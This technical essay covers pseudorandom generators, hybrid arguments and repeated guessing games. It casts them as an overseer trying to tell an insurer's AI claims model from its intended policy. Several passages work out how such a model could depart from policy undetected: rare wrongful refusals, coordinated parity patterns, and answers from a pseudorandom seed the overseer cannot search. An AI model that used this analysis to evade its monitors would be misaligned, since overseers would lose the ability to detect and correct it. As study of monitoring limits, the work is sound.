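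A predictor is easy to turn into a test that distinguishes the model's records from coin tosses. Suppose a predictor reads the first 399 answers and predicts the 400th correctly with probability ½ + δ. The test runs this predictor on a record and outputs 1 if the forecast matches the 400th answer. It outputs 1 on half of all coin-toss records and on a fraction ½ + δ of the model's, so its advantage is δ, the same as the predictor's advantage over guessing.

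Turning a test into a predictor is harder. Suppose a test D outputs 1 more often on the model's records than on coin tosses, and its advantage is ε. (If it outputs 1 less often, swap its outputs.) Moraitaki and Pulling (2026), in *Crypto Basics 1*, outline the usual proof, known as the hybrid argument. It connects the two processes by a chain of mixed records, in which the first i answers come from the model and the rest from a coin. For a record of four answers, with x for the model's answers and r for coin tosses, the chain is:

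| Mixed record | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₀ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ |
| H₁ | x₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ |
| H₂ | x₁ | x₂ | r₃ | r₄ |
| H₃ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | r₄ |
| H₄ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |

Let pᵢ be the probability that D outputs 1 on Hᵢ. In a chain for n answers, H₀ is pure coin tosses and Hₙ is the model's record, so

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀ = ε.

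The n differences add up to ε, so at least one is ε/n or more. The proof loses a factor of n here because D's advantage may be spread evenly over all the positions.

Suppose the difference at position i is at least ε/n. A predictor that has read the model's first i − 1 answers can forecast the next one as follows:

1. It tosses a coin to choose a provisional answer c, and tosses n − i more coins to fill in the later answers.
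2. It runs D on the completed record.
3. If D outputs 1, it forecasts c. Otherwise it forecasts the opposite of c.

Half the time c happens to be the model's answer. The completed record then has the same distribution as Hᵢ, and the forecast is right if D outputs 1, which has probability pᵢ. The other half of the time c is wrong, and the forecast is right if D outputs 0. Let b be the probability that D outputs 1 in this case. Since Hᵢ₋₁ has a coin toss at position i, it is an even mixture of the two cases, so pᵢ₋₁ = (pᵢ + b)/2. The probability of a correct forecast is therefore

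½pᵢ + ½(1 − b) = ½ + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁) ≥ ½ + ε/n.

The predictor runs D only once, so it needs little more compute than D. An overseer that can tell the model's answers from coin tosses can therefore predict at least one of those answers better than chance.

### What the factor n costs

The improvement on chance may be far too small to use. If a test has an advantage of 0.01 on records of 1,000 answers, the proof guarantees only that a predictor beats chance by 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001, at some position. Its forecasts at that position would be right 50.001 per cent of the time.

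Confirming such an edge takes an enormous number of observations. Over N forecasts, the fraction that a guesser gets right varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N). For an edge δ to be twice that size, N must be about 1/δ², which is ten billion for an edge of 0.00001. Suppose the insurer's model answers 1,000 borderline claims a day and starts each day with a fresh seed. The same test would take very different lengths of time to give a clear result, depending on how the overseer used it:

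| Use of the test | Advantage or edge | Observations needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on each day's whole record | 0.01 | 10,000 records | 27 years |
| Use it to forecast every answer | 0.00001 on average | 10 billion answers | 27,000 years |
| Use it to forecast only the guaranteed position | 0.00001 | 10 billion answers, one a day | 27 million years |

The 27-year figure is for a test that outputs 1 on about half of all coin-toss records. A test that almost never outputs 1 on coin-toss records, but does so on 1 per cent of the model's records, would probably expose the model within 300 days. In either case, the overseer can show that the answers aren't random long before it can show that its forecasts beat chance.

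The guarantee is a worst case, and an overseer may do much better. Suppose the model answers yes to each claim with probability 0.5004. A test that counts the yeses in a record of 1,000 answers has an advantage of about 0.01, as before. But an overseer that always forecasts yes has an edge of 0.0004 at every position, which is 40 times the guarantee, and it can confirm that edge with about six million answers.

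Theorists have tried to avoid the loss altogether. *On Beating the Hybrid Argument* (Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues, 2013) studies what would follow if they could. *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* (Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026) explains why the standard predictor can't always do better. Its example is a test that accepts (outputs 1 on) any string that differs from one of the generator's outputs by at most a set number of bits. That number depends on the output: one for some, two for others, and so on. Each step in the chain replaces another of the generator's bits with a random one, and moves only a small share of the outputs outside the accepted region. The test can recognise the generator almost perfectly, yet the standard predictor does only slightly better than guessing at any single position.

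Doron and colleagues avoid the loss for tests that accept very few strings and are also "insensitive", meaning that flipping one random bit of a rejected string rarely makes the test accept it. They turn such a test into a predictor that fills in a randomly chosen missing bit. The predictor is right with probability at least ½ + 1/16 on any string that the test accepts. An overseer could confirm a 1/16 advantage over guessing with about 256 observations.

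The predictor makes two copies of the string, with a 0 in the missing place in one and a 1 in the other. If the test accepts only one copy, the predictor chooses that one. If it accepts both, the predictor flips the same randomly chosen bit in each copy and tries again. If a flip makes the test reject both, the predictor undoes it and tries another. Because the test accepts so few strings, these random steps soon reach the edge of the accepted region, where many single flips lead outside. The test will then often accept the copy that began as the true string and reject the other, while insensitivity makes the opposite result rare.

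The larger edge takes more compute. If the test has size n and accepts at most 2ᵏ strings, the predictor's size is about n × k. Doron and colleagues also prove that any method that treats the test as a black box and succeeds at a constant fraction of the positions needs a predictor at least roughly that large. A smaller predictor requires a stronger condition on the test: if a string that the test accepts has any neighbours that it rejects, it must have many of them. The predictor can then be almost as small as the test, though its guaranteed edge is smaller than 1/16 for long strings.

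These results are of little help to an overseer that wants to forecast the next claim, because the predictor has to read all the other answers, including the later ones. The predictor could reconstruct an answer deleted from yesterday's record. The theorem also doesn't apply to many ordinary statistical tests, because it requires a test that almost never accepts coin tosses. For example, a test that accepts a record of 1,000 answers when more than 531 are yeses would accept about one coin-toss record in 40.

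### From coin tosses to whole policies

The insurer's intended policy doesn't decide every claim by coin toss, so the overseer needs to compare the model with something more complicated than random bits. Indistinguishability can be defined for any two processes, and Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use it to compare a language model's text with real documents. They prove that optimising a recurrent neural network to predict the next token yields a model that can continue a document so that no test with a description of bounded length can distinguish the k tokens it generates from the document's real next k tokens. The network size needed grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the document's length.

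For policies, let a test choose up to q claims, submit them one at a time, and read the answers. It may use earlier answers to choose later claims, and it has s steps in total. "The overseer cannot tell the actual policy from the intended one" then means that, for every test within these limits,

|Pr[the test outputs 1 on the actual policy] − Pr[the test outputs 1 on the intended policy]| ≤ ε.

The number of answers q replaces the length n. The statement covers every test within the budget, including tests nobody has thought of, so it is much stronger than saying that the overseer looked and found nothing.

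If the statement is true, it limits the harm the model can do. Suppose an audit fits within the test budget and would find a bad payment in 2 per cent of batches under the intended policy. With ε = 0.01, it must find one in 1 to 3 per cent of batches under the actual policy, because otherwise the audit itself would be a test that distinguished the two policies. Moraitaki and Pulling make the same point about pseudorandom bits. If a program behaved noticeably differently with them than with random bits, the program itself would be a test that distinguished the two.

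The statement doesn't rule out harm that is rarer than ε, that the audit can't recognise within s steps, or that shows only over more than q answers. It also allows the policies to differ on claims that no efficient search would find. Goldreich proves a result of this kind for any efficient program that replaces its random bits with pseudorandom ones. No efficient "finder" can pick an input on which an efficient "tester" detects a noticeable difference in the program's behaviour, though such inputs may still exist.

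Suppose the model follows the intended policy except on 1 claim in 1,000, chosen at random, where it refuses an honest claimant. Suppose also that the overseer can recognise a wrong refusal by checking it. With one answer to check, the overseer's advantage is 0.001. With q answers, the chance of finding at least one departure is

1 − 0.999^q.

This is just under 1 per cent for 10 answers, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000. At ε = 0.01, the overseer needs at least 11 answers to tell the two policies apart. More compute wouldn't help it do so with 10, because the policies are statistically close over that many answers. It needs more answers, and it can collect 3,000 in three days.

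If the model departs from its intended policy on borderline claims, where that policy is to toss a fair coin, no single refusal looks wrong. Refusing 1 in 1,000 of these claims without tossing the coin lowers its overall approval rate only from 50 to 49.95 per cent. An overseer would need about four million answers to confirm that difference, which would take 11 years at 1,000 borderline claims a day.

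The departures might also all occur in one kind of claim, such as hail damage to greenhouses. An overseer that thought to submit greenhouse claims would notice the departures at once. The two policies are then distinguishable under the definition, even if the actual overseer never thinks of greenhouses.

In these examples, the departures are independent, so evidence from single answers adds up. Goldreich proves with another hybrid argument that if no efficient test has an advantage greater than ε on one sample, none has an advantage greater than about qε on q independent samples. The proof requires the tester to be able to generate samples from both processes efficiently. An insurer that can state its intended policy only as "pay the honest claims" may have no program that follows it, and then the overseer has no samples to compare the model's answers with.

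The limit of qε doesn't apply if the model coordinates its answers. Suppose the intended policy is to toss a fair coin for each of a day's 1,000 borderline claims. The model tosses a coin for the first 999, then chooses the last answer so that the total number of yeses is even. Any 999 of its answers have the same distribution as coin tosses, so an overseer that leaves out even one answer has an advantage of zero, however much compute it has. An overseer that counts all the yeses has an advantage of ½ after one day. The chance that coin tosses would give an even total 20 days in a row is about one in a million. This overseer can also forecast each day's last answer with certainty from the first 999. In the hybrid argument for this test, the first 999 differences are zero and the last is ½.

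The model might pick a fixed subset of the day's positions, unknown to the overseer, and always make their total even. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so the overseer couldn't try them all. But according to the University of Ottawa lecture, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, will find the pattern when the arithmetic tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. The overseer would need slightly more than 1,000 daily records, which is about three years' worth.

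If the model instead answers each borderline claim with a pseudorandom function of the claim's code, no efficient test will find a pattern, as long as each claim comes up only once. The overseer cannot tell this policy from the intended one, although their statistical distance is almost 1 once the record is much longer than the seed. Pseudorandomness is defined only against tests that don't have the seed. A claimant who learned the seed could work out which borderline claims the model would pay and file only those. The overseer, expecting the model to pay about 10 of this claimant's 20 borderline claims, might then notice that it had paid them all.

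## What has to be hard to compute

Every general construction of a pseudorandom generator assumes that some problem is hard. How hard the problem must be depends on whether the model must use less compute than the overseer testing it or may use more.

### Two kinds of generator

A cryptographic generator must fool testers that have more time than it uses. Budinich and Fortnow require it to run in polynomial time and to fool circuits of every polynomial size, so a generator that takes n² steps to write n answers must still fool circuits of size n³ or even n¹⁰⁰. A complexity generator only has to fool circuits of size n, to within an advantage of 1/n, and it may take up to 2ˡ steps on a seed of l bits. With a seed of 3 log₂ n bits, that allows n³ steps, far more than its testers have.

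The two definitions put their quantifiers in a different order:

- **Cryptographic:** there is one generator that, for every polynomial, fools all testers of that size.
- **Complexity:** for every tester size, there is a generator that fools all testers of that size.

The model chooses a cryptographic generator before the overseer's compute is fixed. It chooses a complexity generator afterward, so that generator may take more compute to run than the overseer has. A model with sufficiently more compute than its overseer therefore needs only a complexity generator. It needs a cryptographic one if the overseer may have more compute than the model, or may gain compute later.

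| | Cryptographic generator | Complexity generator |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | One fixed polynomial in n | Up to 2ˡ steps for a seed of l bits |
| Testers it fools | Circuits of every polynomial size | Circuits of size n |
| Seed for n answers | n^δ bits, for any chosen δ > 0 | C log n bits, for some constant C |
| Exists exactly if | One-way functions exist | Some problem on l-bit inputs is solvable in 2^(O(l)) steps but has no circuits of size 2^(εl), for some ε > 0 |

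### From a hard problem to random-looking answers

A cryptographic generator that doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function. Anyone can compute the output from the seed, but no efficient program can recover a seed from a typical output. If one could, the overseer could use it to tell the model's records from coin tosses, because it would often find a seed for the model's records and almost never find one for coin tosses. A cryptographic generator rules out any such efficient test. The other half of the condition, that a generator can be built from any one-way function, is much harder to prove. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Luby and Levin published the proof in 1999.

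Complexity generators come from a construction by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson. It starts with a function f that takes l bits and returns one, and that circuits of a certain size can hardly guess better than chance. The generator then does two things:

1. It fixes a set of l seed positions for each answer, chosen so that any two sets share at most log₂ n positions.
2. To produce answer i, it reads the seed bits in set i and applies f to them.

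Suppose a predictor could forecast answer i from the earlier answers. Fix the seed bits outside set i at values for which the predictor does well. Each earlier answer now depends on at most log₂ n of the free bits, so a table with at most n entries can supply it. Together, the tables and the predictor form a circuit that guesses f better than chance, and its size is about n² plus the size of the predictor. If f is hard for circuits of that size, no such predictor exists. Impagliazzo and Wigderson later showed that f need only be hard enough that every small circuit gets it wrong on at least one input, because they could turn such a function into one that is hard to guess on most inputs.

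The model has to compute f, which may take time exponential in l. But l can be a multiple of log n, because 2^(εl) only has to exceed some fixed power of n. Time exponential in l is then polynomial in n, so the model's work is a fixed power of the overseer's budget.

The assumption about f means that some long computations have no shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem proves this for programs by showing that they can solve more problems when given more time. Small circuits are harder to rule out because a designer can spend any amount of effort on the circuit for one input length and build the results into it. A small overseer trained with a lot of compute is such a circuit. The assumption still applies to it because only the size of the finished circuit counts.

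### An overseer with a trillion gates

Suppose the overseer is a circuit of 10¹² gates, so log₂ n is about 39.9. According to Doron and colleagues, the best construction from the assumption in the table has C ≈ 8. Ignoring constant factors, its seed has about 319 bits, and the generator takes the eighth power of the overseer's size, or 10⁹⁶ steps, which is more than any model could run. Part of this running time comes from the hybrid argument, which loses so much that f has to be hard for circuits of at least the cube of the overseer's size. Computing f therefore takes roughly 10³⁶ steps or more.

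The same four researchers had earlier reduced the generator's running time to just above the overseer's. They made the stronger assumption that some exponential-time problem is hard even for circuits that can toss coins and make lucky guesses. With an exponent of 1.01 instead of 8, the seed has 41 bits and the generator takes about 1.3 × 10¹² steps.

A larger overseer could find a seed that short among the 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 trillion) possible seeds. Before each claim, it rules out every seed that conflicts with an earlier answer, then forecasts the answer that most of the remaining seeds give. Each wrong forecast eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds, so the overseer can be wrong at most 41 times, however many claims there are. Running the generator separately on every seed takes about 3 × 10²⁴ steps, although Doron and colleagues note that evaluating a generator on all its seeds together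 often takes fewer steps. The original overseer can't do this because it has less than one gate per seed.

A cryptographic generator can't have a seed of only C log n bits, because a polynomial-size tester could try all n^C seeds. Suppose the model uses a 128-bit seed and takes 10,000 steps to compute each answer. If no attack is better than trying every seed, the search takes about 10⁴³ steps. Each extra bit doubles the search and adds little to the model's work, so the model could offset a thousandfold increase in the overseer's budget with ten more bits. With a complexity generator, the model would need at least a thousand times as much compute.

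The alternative from the earlier discussion of hidden forecasts is to run all the programs that the overseer might be using and answer against their weighted majority. For 1,000 candidate programs, each taking 10¹² steps, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Seed | Model's work | Steps to search the seeds | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic generator (example) | 128 bits | 10⁴ steps per answer | 10⁴³ | This generator is secure |
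| Complexity generator, C ≈ 8 | 319 bits | 10⁹⁶ steps in all | 10¹⁹² | An exponential-time problem without small circuits |
| Complexity generator, C = 1.01 | 41 bits | 1.3 × 10¹² steps in all | 3 × 10²⁴ | A stronger assumption of the same kind |
| Running 1,000 predictors | None | 10¹⁵ steps per answer | Nothing to search | Knowing the predictors |

Running the predictors needs no unproved assumption, but it protects the model only against programs on its list. The model could try to list every circuit with 10¹² gates. Each gate takes about 82 bits to describe (its type and its two inputs), so there are about 2 to the power of 8.2 × 10¹³ circuits. Even if the model could somehow run them all, the bound on the overseer's accuracy would fall to 51 per cent only after about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ borderline claims, which would take the insurer nearly 800 billion years.

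Counting circuits also shows that the part of the generator in doubt is the program that computes its records. A public list could hold 2⁵⁸ records, each made of 1,000 coin tosses. For any one circuit with 10¹² gates, there is some chance that its average output on the list differs by more than 0.01 from its average output on fresh coin tosses. That chance is so small that the sum over all such circuits is below 1. Some list therefore fools every one of them, including circuits whose designers have read it, and the model needs only 58 random bits to pick a record. This argument requires no hardness assumptions, but the list would fill about 36 million terabytes, and replacing it with a program that computes the records does require them. A model that can toss 1,000 coins in private needs neither the list nor the program.

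### The assumptions in December 2026

A cryptographic generator can exist only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Anyone given a seed can quickly check whether it produces a given record by running the generator. If P = NP, an efficient overseer could therefore determine whether any seed produces the record, and so recognise the model's records.

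A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that one-way functions exist. Problems in NP might be hard only on rare, contrived inputs, while a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical outputs. The proof also would not establish the assumption behind complexity generators, because P ≠ NP is not a claim about circuits of exponential size.

If P = NP, on the other hand, complexity generators would certainly exist. Most functions on l bits have no circuit much smaller than 2ˡ/l gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. Each function can be written as a table of its 2ˡ values. If P = NP, a program can find the alphabetically first table that no small circuit computes, in time polynomial in the table's length and so exponential in l. The function in that table can therefore be computed in exponential time but has no small circuits, as the construction requires. A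 proof of P = NP would rule out cryptographic generators, but a model with polynomially more compute than the overseer could still look random to it.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, and two leading complexity theorists disagree about how long it will stay open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). His reason is that a proof has to rule out every efficient algorithm, and nobody has a good approach to that. A week earlier, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). AI systems had by then proved lower bounds that he had expected to be almost as hard to prove as P ≠ NP.

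Proving that either kind of generator exists would also settle questions about BPP, the class of problems that efficient programs can solve with coin tosses. With a complexity generator, such a program could try all n^C seeds and take the majority answer instead of tossing coins, so P would equal BPP. A cryptographic generator has more seeds, but trying them all would still take less than exponential time. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), Fortnow named even this weaker result as a simpler problem that people should attempt before P versus NP.

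Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 include a result in this direction, a full derandomization of logarithmic space. The result shows that programs with only about log n bits of memory, where n is the size of the problem, gain nothing essential from coin tosses. OpenAI has since posted a computer-checked proof, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). But for a problem of size 10¹², log n is about 40 bits, and the result doesn't cover an overseer with 10¹² gates, which can use far more memory than that. Removing coin tosses from such small-memory programs also doesn't automatically provide a generator.

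#### VP and VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that circuits that only add and multiply need at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates to compute the permanent of an n × n table. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If the unknown constant is taken to be 1, the bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 table is about three million gates, or three for each entry in the table.

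The proof that VP ≠ VNP has little bearing on an overseer, because an overseer is not limited to adding and multiplying. Fortnow points out that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates may be much more powerful, and that even the closest statement about those circuits does not follow from VP ≠ VNP. The result therefore does not establish that one-way functions or complexity generators exist. The proof is some evidence that lower bounds are within reach. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that it raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent.

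#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Aaronson's confidence had been at 97 per cent until October, when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. Two companies found faster algorithms independently. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one that an internal Claude model found without human input, and it also counts the solutions. OpenAI's algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes it, takes a polynomial number of steps times

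2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The saving grows very slowly with n. If the hidden constant is 1, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the version achieving the stated bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

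Even a practical version of the algorithm might not help an overseer search for a seed. To write the search as a 3-SAT problem, the overseer would normally add a variable for each gate in the generator. A generator with a 128-bit seed and 10,000 gates gives a problem with more than 10,000 variables, so the algorithm's exponent would have to be almost eighty times smaller than the number of variables just to match trying every seed. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, which cryptographers have used to build candidate one-way functions. The refutation gives no faster algorithm for Subset Sum.

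The refutation leaves one-way functions possible, because they need only resist polynomial-time attacks and the new running time is still far above polynomial. Complexity generators need a problem of truly exponential difficulty, but only one, and it doesn't have to be in NP. The refutation shows that 3-SAT is easier than most theorists believed, which is a reason to be less confident in similar beliefs about other problems.

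#### Lattice problems

A broken candidate one-way function is a more direct threat to a model that already uses a generator built on it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use lattice problems to build one-way functions that they hope quantum computers cannot invert. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, using it to break encryption would take more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe, and the scheme it would break is not widely used. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the US lattice standards,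 but the group expects the attack to improve.

One-way functions could still exist after such an attack, since a single function that survives every attack is enough. Complexity generators rest on a different assumption, so the attack doesn't rule them out either. But the insurer's model has to use one particular function, and Aaronson expects some of the algorithms now being discovered to break cryptosystems already in use. If one of them broke the model's function, an overseer that had kept the old records might be able to recover the seed and then forecast every later answer computed from it.

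## Repeated guessing games between unequal players

An overseer can exploit a short seed without finding it, by ruling out the seeds that conflict with the model's answers. The model's resulting loss depends on how many random bits it has for each round and how much the overseer can compute.

### Unlimited compute against few random bits

Suppose the model has b random bits for n rounds of matching pennies, and the overseer knows the model's program but not the bits. Budinich and Fortnow prove that an overseer with unlimited compute can win an average of at least 1 − b/n pennies a round. The overseer needs no random bits of its own, and the result holds even if the model's program reacts to the overseer's past forecasts. The method is the same elimination as for seeds. In each round, the overseer forecasts the answer that most of the remaining b-bit strings would produce, then eliminates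 the strings inconsistent with the model's actual answer.

Let p be the majority's share of the remaining strings, so p is at least ½. The remaining strings are all equally likely, so the forecast is right with probability p and earns 2p − 1 pennies on average. The answer also shortens the list. A fraction p of the strings survives if the forecast was right, and a fraction 1 − p if it was wrong. If the length of the list is measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of strings), it falls on average by

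H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The graph of H bends downward, with H(½) = 1 and H(1) = 0, so between those points it lies on or above the straight line 2 − 2p. Therefore

(2p − 1) + H(p) ≥ 1.

Each round thus brings the overseer at least one unit on average, counting pennies and bits together. The list starts at b bits and can't fall below zero, so the overseer collects at most b bits in the whole game. Over n rounds, it therefore wins at least n − b pennies on average.

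With 200 random bits and 1,000 rounds, the overseer wins at least 800 pennies on average by forecasting at least 900 rounds correctly. The earlier worst-case limit was one wrong forecast per bit, or 200 in all. The limit on the average is half that, because the forecast is right half the time even when the strings split evenly. However, the overseer's list starts with 2²⁰⁰ strings, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

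The model can't beat this bound, but it can reach it by tossing a fair coin in each of the first 200 rounds and following a fixed pattern afterwards. Other ways of using its randomness may be worse for the model. Hubáček and colleagues extend the theorem from coin tosses to entropy, so that it also covers biased choices. A model that answers yes to each claim with probability 0.9 uses about 0.47 bits of entropy a round, so the theorem guarantees the overseer 0.53 pennies a round. The overseer would win 0.8 pennies a round by always forecasting yes.

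The two players also gain nothing by both using less randomness. A pair of strategies is a γ-equilibrium if neither player could gain more than γ a round by switching. Budinich and Fortnow show that the n-round game has a γ-equilibrium exactly when both players have at least (1 − γ)n random bits. For a 0.1-equilibrium over 1,000 rounds, each player needs at least 900 random bits.

Players who care less about later rounds need fewer coin tosses. Suppose a penny won in one round is worth 1 per cent less than a penny won in the round before. An endless game is then worth at most 100 pennies in today's terms. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula, 459 coin tosses are enough to keep either side's total gain from switching strategies below one penny, because all the rounds after the 459th are together worth less than a penny.

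#### When the players have something to lose

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Players whose interests partly coincide can sometimes replace randomness with threats. Hubáček and colleagues add two moves to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". Two cooperators get 3 each. A player who picks heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, and a player facing a punisher gets at most −3. In one equilibrium, both players cooperate until the last round and then each toss a coin. Anyone who defects earlier gains 3, but the other player punishes for the rest of the game, so the defector loses at least that much. Each player needs only one random bit, however long the game lasts.

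*Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness* (Arthaud, 2023) classifies repeated games by how many random bits their equilibria need, and finds only two classes. In the first, some equilibrium needs only a fixed number of bits, however many rounds are played. In the second, every equilibrium needs a number of bits that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Zero-sum games in which both players have to randomize are always in the second class.

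### Limited compute on both sides

A real overseer has far too little compute to find the majority vote. Budinich and Fortnow point out that finding the exact majority can require counting the solutions of a hard problem, which is at least as difficult as finding one. They therefore study the game when both players must run in polynomial time. In that case, near-equilibria that use only n^δ random bits over n rounds, for any δ > 0, exist if and only if one-way functions exist. For a million rounds and δ = ½, that is 1,000 bits instead of a million.

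If one-way functions exist, both players can take their picks from cryptographic generators. An efficient strategy that won more than n⁻ᵏ pennies a round on average against such a generator would have to win that much in at least one round. It would then predict that pick better than chance, which a cryptographic generator rules out.

If one-way functions don't exist, neither do cryptographic pseudorandom generators, and some efficient predictor beats chance against any player with a short seed. Since the players can't both be winning, at least one of them would do better by switching to such a predictor. Budinich and Fortnow give the predictor an edge in every round of their proof, but the theorem they rely on guarantees an edge in only one. Their conclusion still holds because an edge in one of n rounds is enough to break the equilibrium, but the average gain is n times smaller than in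 their proof.

#### A small overseer against a larger model

Budinich and Fortnow also prove a theorem for unequal players. Here the overseer plays the part of the slower player and the model that of the faster one:

| | Overseer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Circuits of at most nᵏ gates, for a fixed k | Any polynomial |
| Random bits | n^δ | M log₂ n, where M > Ck |
| Source of its picks | Cryptographic generator | Complexity generator |
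| What this relies on | One-way functions | An exponential-time problem without small circuits |

C is the constant in the complexity generator's seed length. The exponent k must be slightly greater than 2 so that the overseer can run its own generator. Under these conditions, for any ε > 0 and enough rounds, neither side can gain more than ε per round by changing its strategy.

If the game lasts 1,000 rounds and k = 3, the overseer has a billion gates. With C ≈ 8, the model needs a seed of about 240 bits and about 10⁷² steps, which is too many to run. Under the stronger hardness assumption, C is about 1.01, and the model needs only about 30 bits and 1.2 billion steps. Against a 30-bit seed, an overseer with unlimited compute would make about 15 wrong forecasts on average, while one with a billion gates would make about 500.

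The theorem also protects the overseer, which can run its generator within its nᵏ compute limit and still be safe from a model that uses any polynomial amount of compute. Hibbard warned that a sufficiently large opponent will defeat computed randomness. If one-way functions exist, that opponent must be more than polynomially larger than the overseer, and a model with a thousand times the overseer's hardware may fall well short of that. But this protection only guarantees the overseer the value of the game, which is forecasting half the answers correctly.

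### If one-way functions did not exist

Hubáček and colleagues prove that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient overseer can gain an edge over any efficient model that has too few random bits. In matching pennies, the overseer can gain this edge even when the model is only one bit short.

Suppose the overseer picks by coin toss while the model uses at most n − 1 random bits over n rounds. The record of both sides' picks is 2n bits long, but at most 2n − 1 random bits went into it. Without one-way functions, no efficient process can turn random bits into a longer unpredictable record. So some efficient predictor can read the record bit by bit, stop at some point and forecast the next bit noticeably better than chance. It can't beat chance on the overseer's picks, which are coin tosses, so it must do so on the model's. The overseer can toss coins until the predictor stops, use its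 forecast once, and then go back to tossing coins.

#### Learning to impersonate

For zero-sum games in general, Hubáček and colleagues use a learning algorithm from Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate*. In that paper, Bob and Alice share a secret key, and Bob identifies himself with messages he computes from it. Eve knows Bob's program but not the key. She listens to Bob's messages and tries to predict the next one well enough to send it in his place. In the guessing game, the model corresponds to Bob, its seed to the key, and the overseer to Eve.

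In each round Eve considers the keys that fit what she has heard. If nearly all of them lead to nearly the same forecast, she picks one and uses its forecast. If they disagree, Bob's next message will favour some keys over others, so she learns about the key by waiting. Let ε be the error she tolerates in the forecast and δ her tolerated chance of failure. Naor and Rothblum show that each round of waiting removes, on average, at least ε²δ/32 bits of her uncertainty about the key. A key of b bits can't supply that for ever, and after at most

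64b/(δ²ε²)

rounds she is ready, with the required probability.

This is a very cautious guarantee. With a 200-bit key and both ε and δ at 0.1, it allows 128 million rounds, whereas the majority vote makes only about 100 mistakes in total. This is partly because Eve's task is harder, since Bob may toss fresh coins before every message and Eve has to recognise when she is ready.

Eve may also need exponential time to find the keys that fit. The function that takes a key and Bob's coin tosses and returns the messages Eve would hear is easy to compute, since it only runs Bob's program. Eve needs to run it backwards, from the messages to a random key that could have produced them. If one-way functions don't exist, she can do this efficiently for typical records, and Naor and Rothblum build an efficient learner from it. (Their theorem requires slightly more, namely that no efficient function is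 hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, even if it is easy to invert at others.) The guarantee for this learner is weaker still, since by their constants it may take up to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ rounds in the same example, or about 450 million years of the insurer's claims.

#### How large an edge?

Hubáček and colleagues' overseer tosses coins until the learner is ready, makes one informed forecast, and tosses coins in every other round. Its average gain is therefore only c/n, for some constant c. Even if the informed forecast were certain to be right, the overseer would win one extra penny in the whole game. For a model with 200 random bits and a game of 1,000 rounds, the three cases compare as follows:

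| Overseer | Proved gain per round | Correct forecasts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited compute | At least 0.8 | At least 900 |
| Efficient, no one-way functions | c/n, so 0.001 at most | 500.5 at most |
| Efficient, model uses a secure generator | None worth noticing | About 500 |

The last two rows are illustrations, because the theorems behind them hold only for large enough n. Hubáček and colleagues leave open, even for matching pennies, whether an efficient overseer could win a constant amount per round if one-way functions didn't exist. One obstacle is that their proof that the learner works covers only records in which the overseer's picks are random. Once the overseer acts on what it has learned, its picks are no longer random, and the model may react to them.

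*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gives a better learner, again assuming that one-way functions don't exist. The learner needs on the order of b/(ε²δ) observations, which is 200,000 times some constant in the example above. It doesn't need to be given the program that produces the messages, and it forecasts well in all but a fraction δ of the rounds. The messages it learns from don't react to its forecasts. That would be true of answers from a model that never saw the overseer's forecasts, but a player in matching pennies sees its opponent's pick after each round and can react to it.

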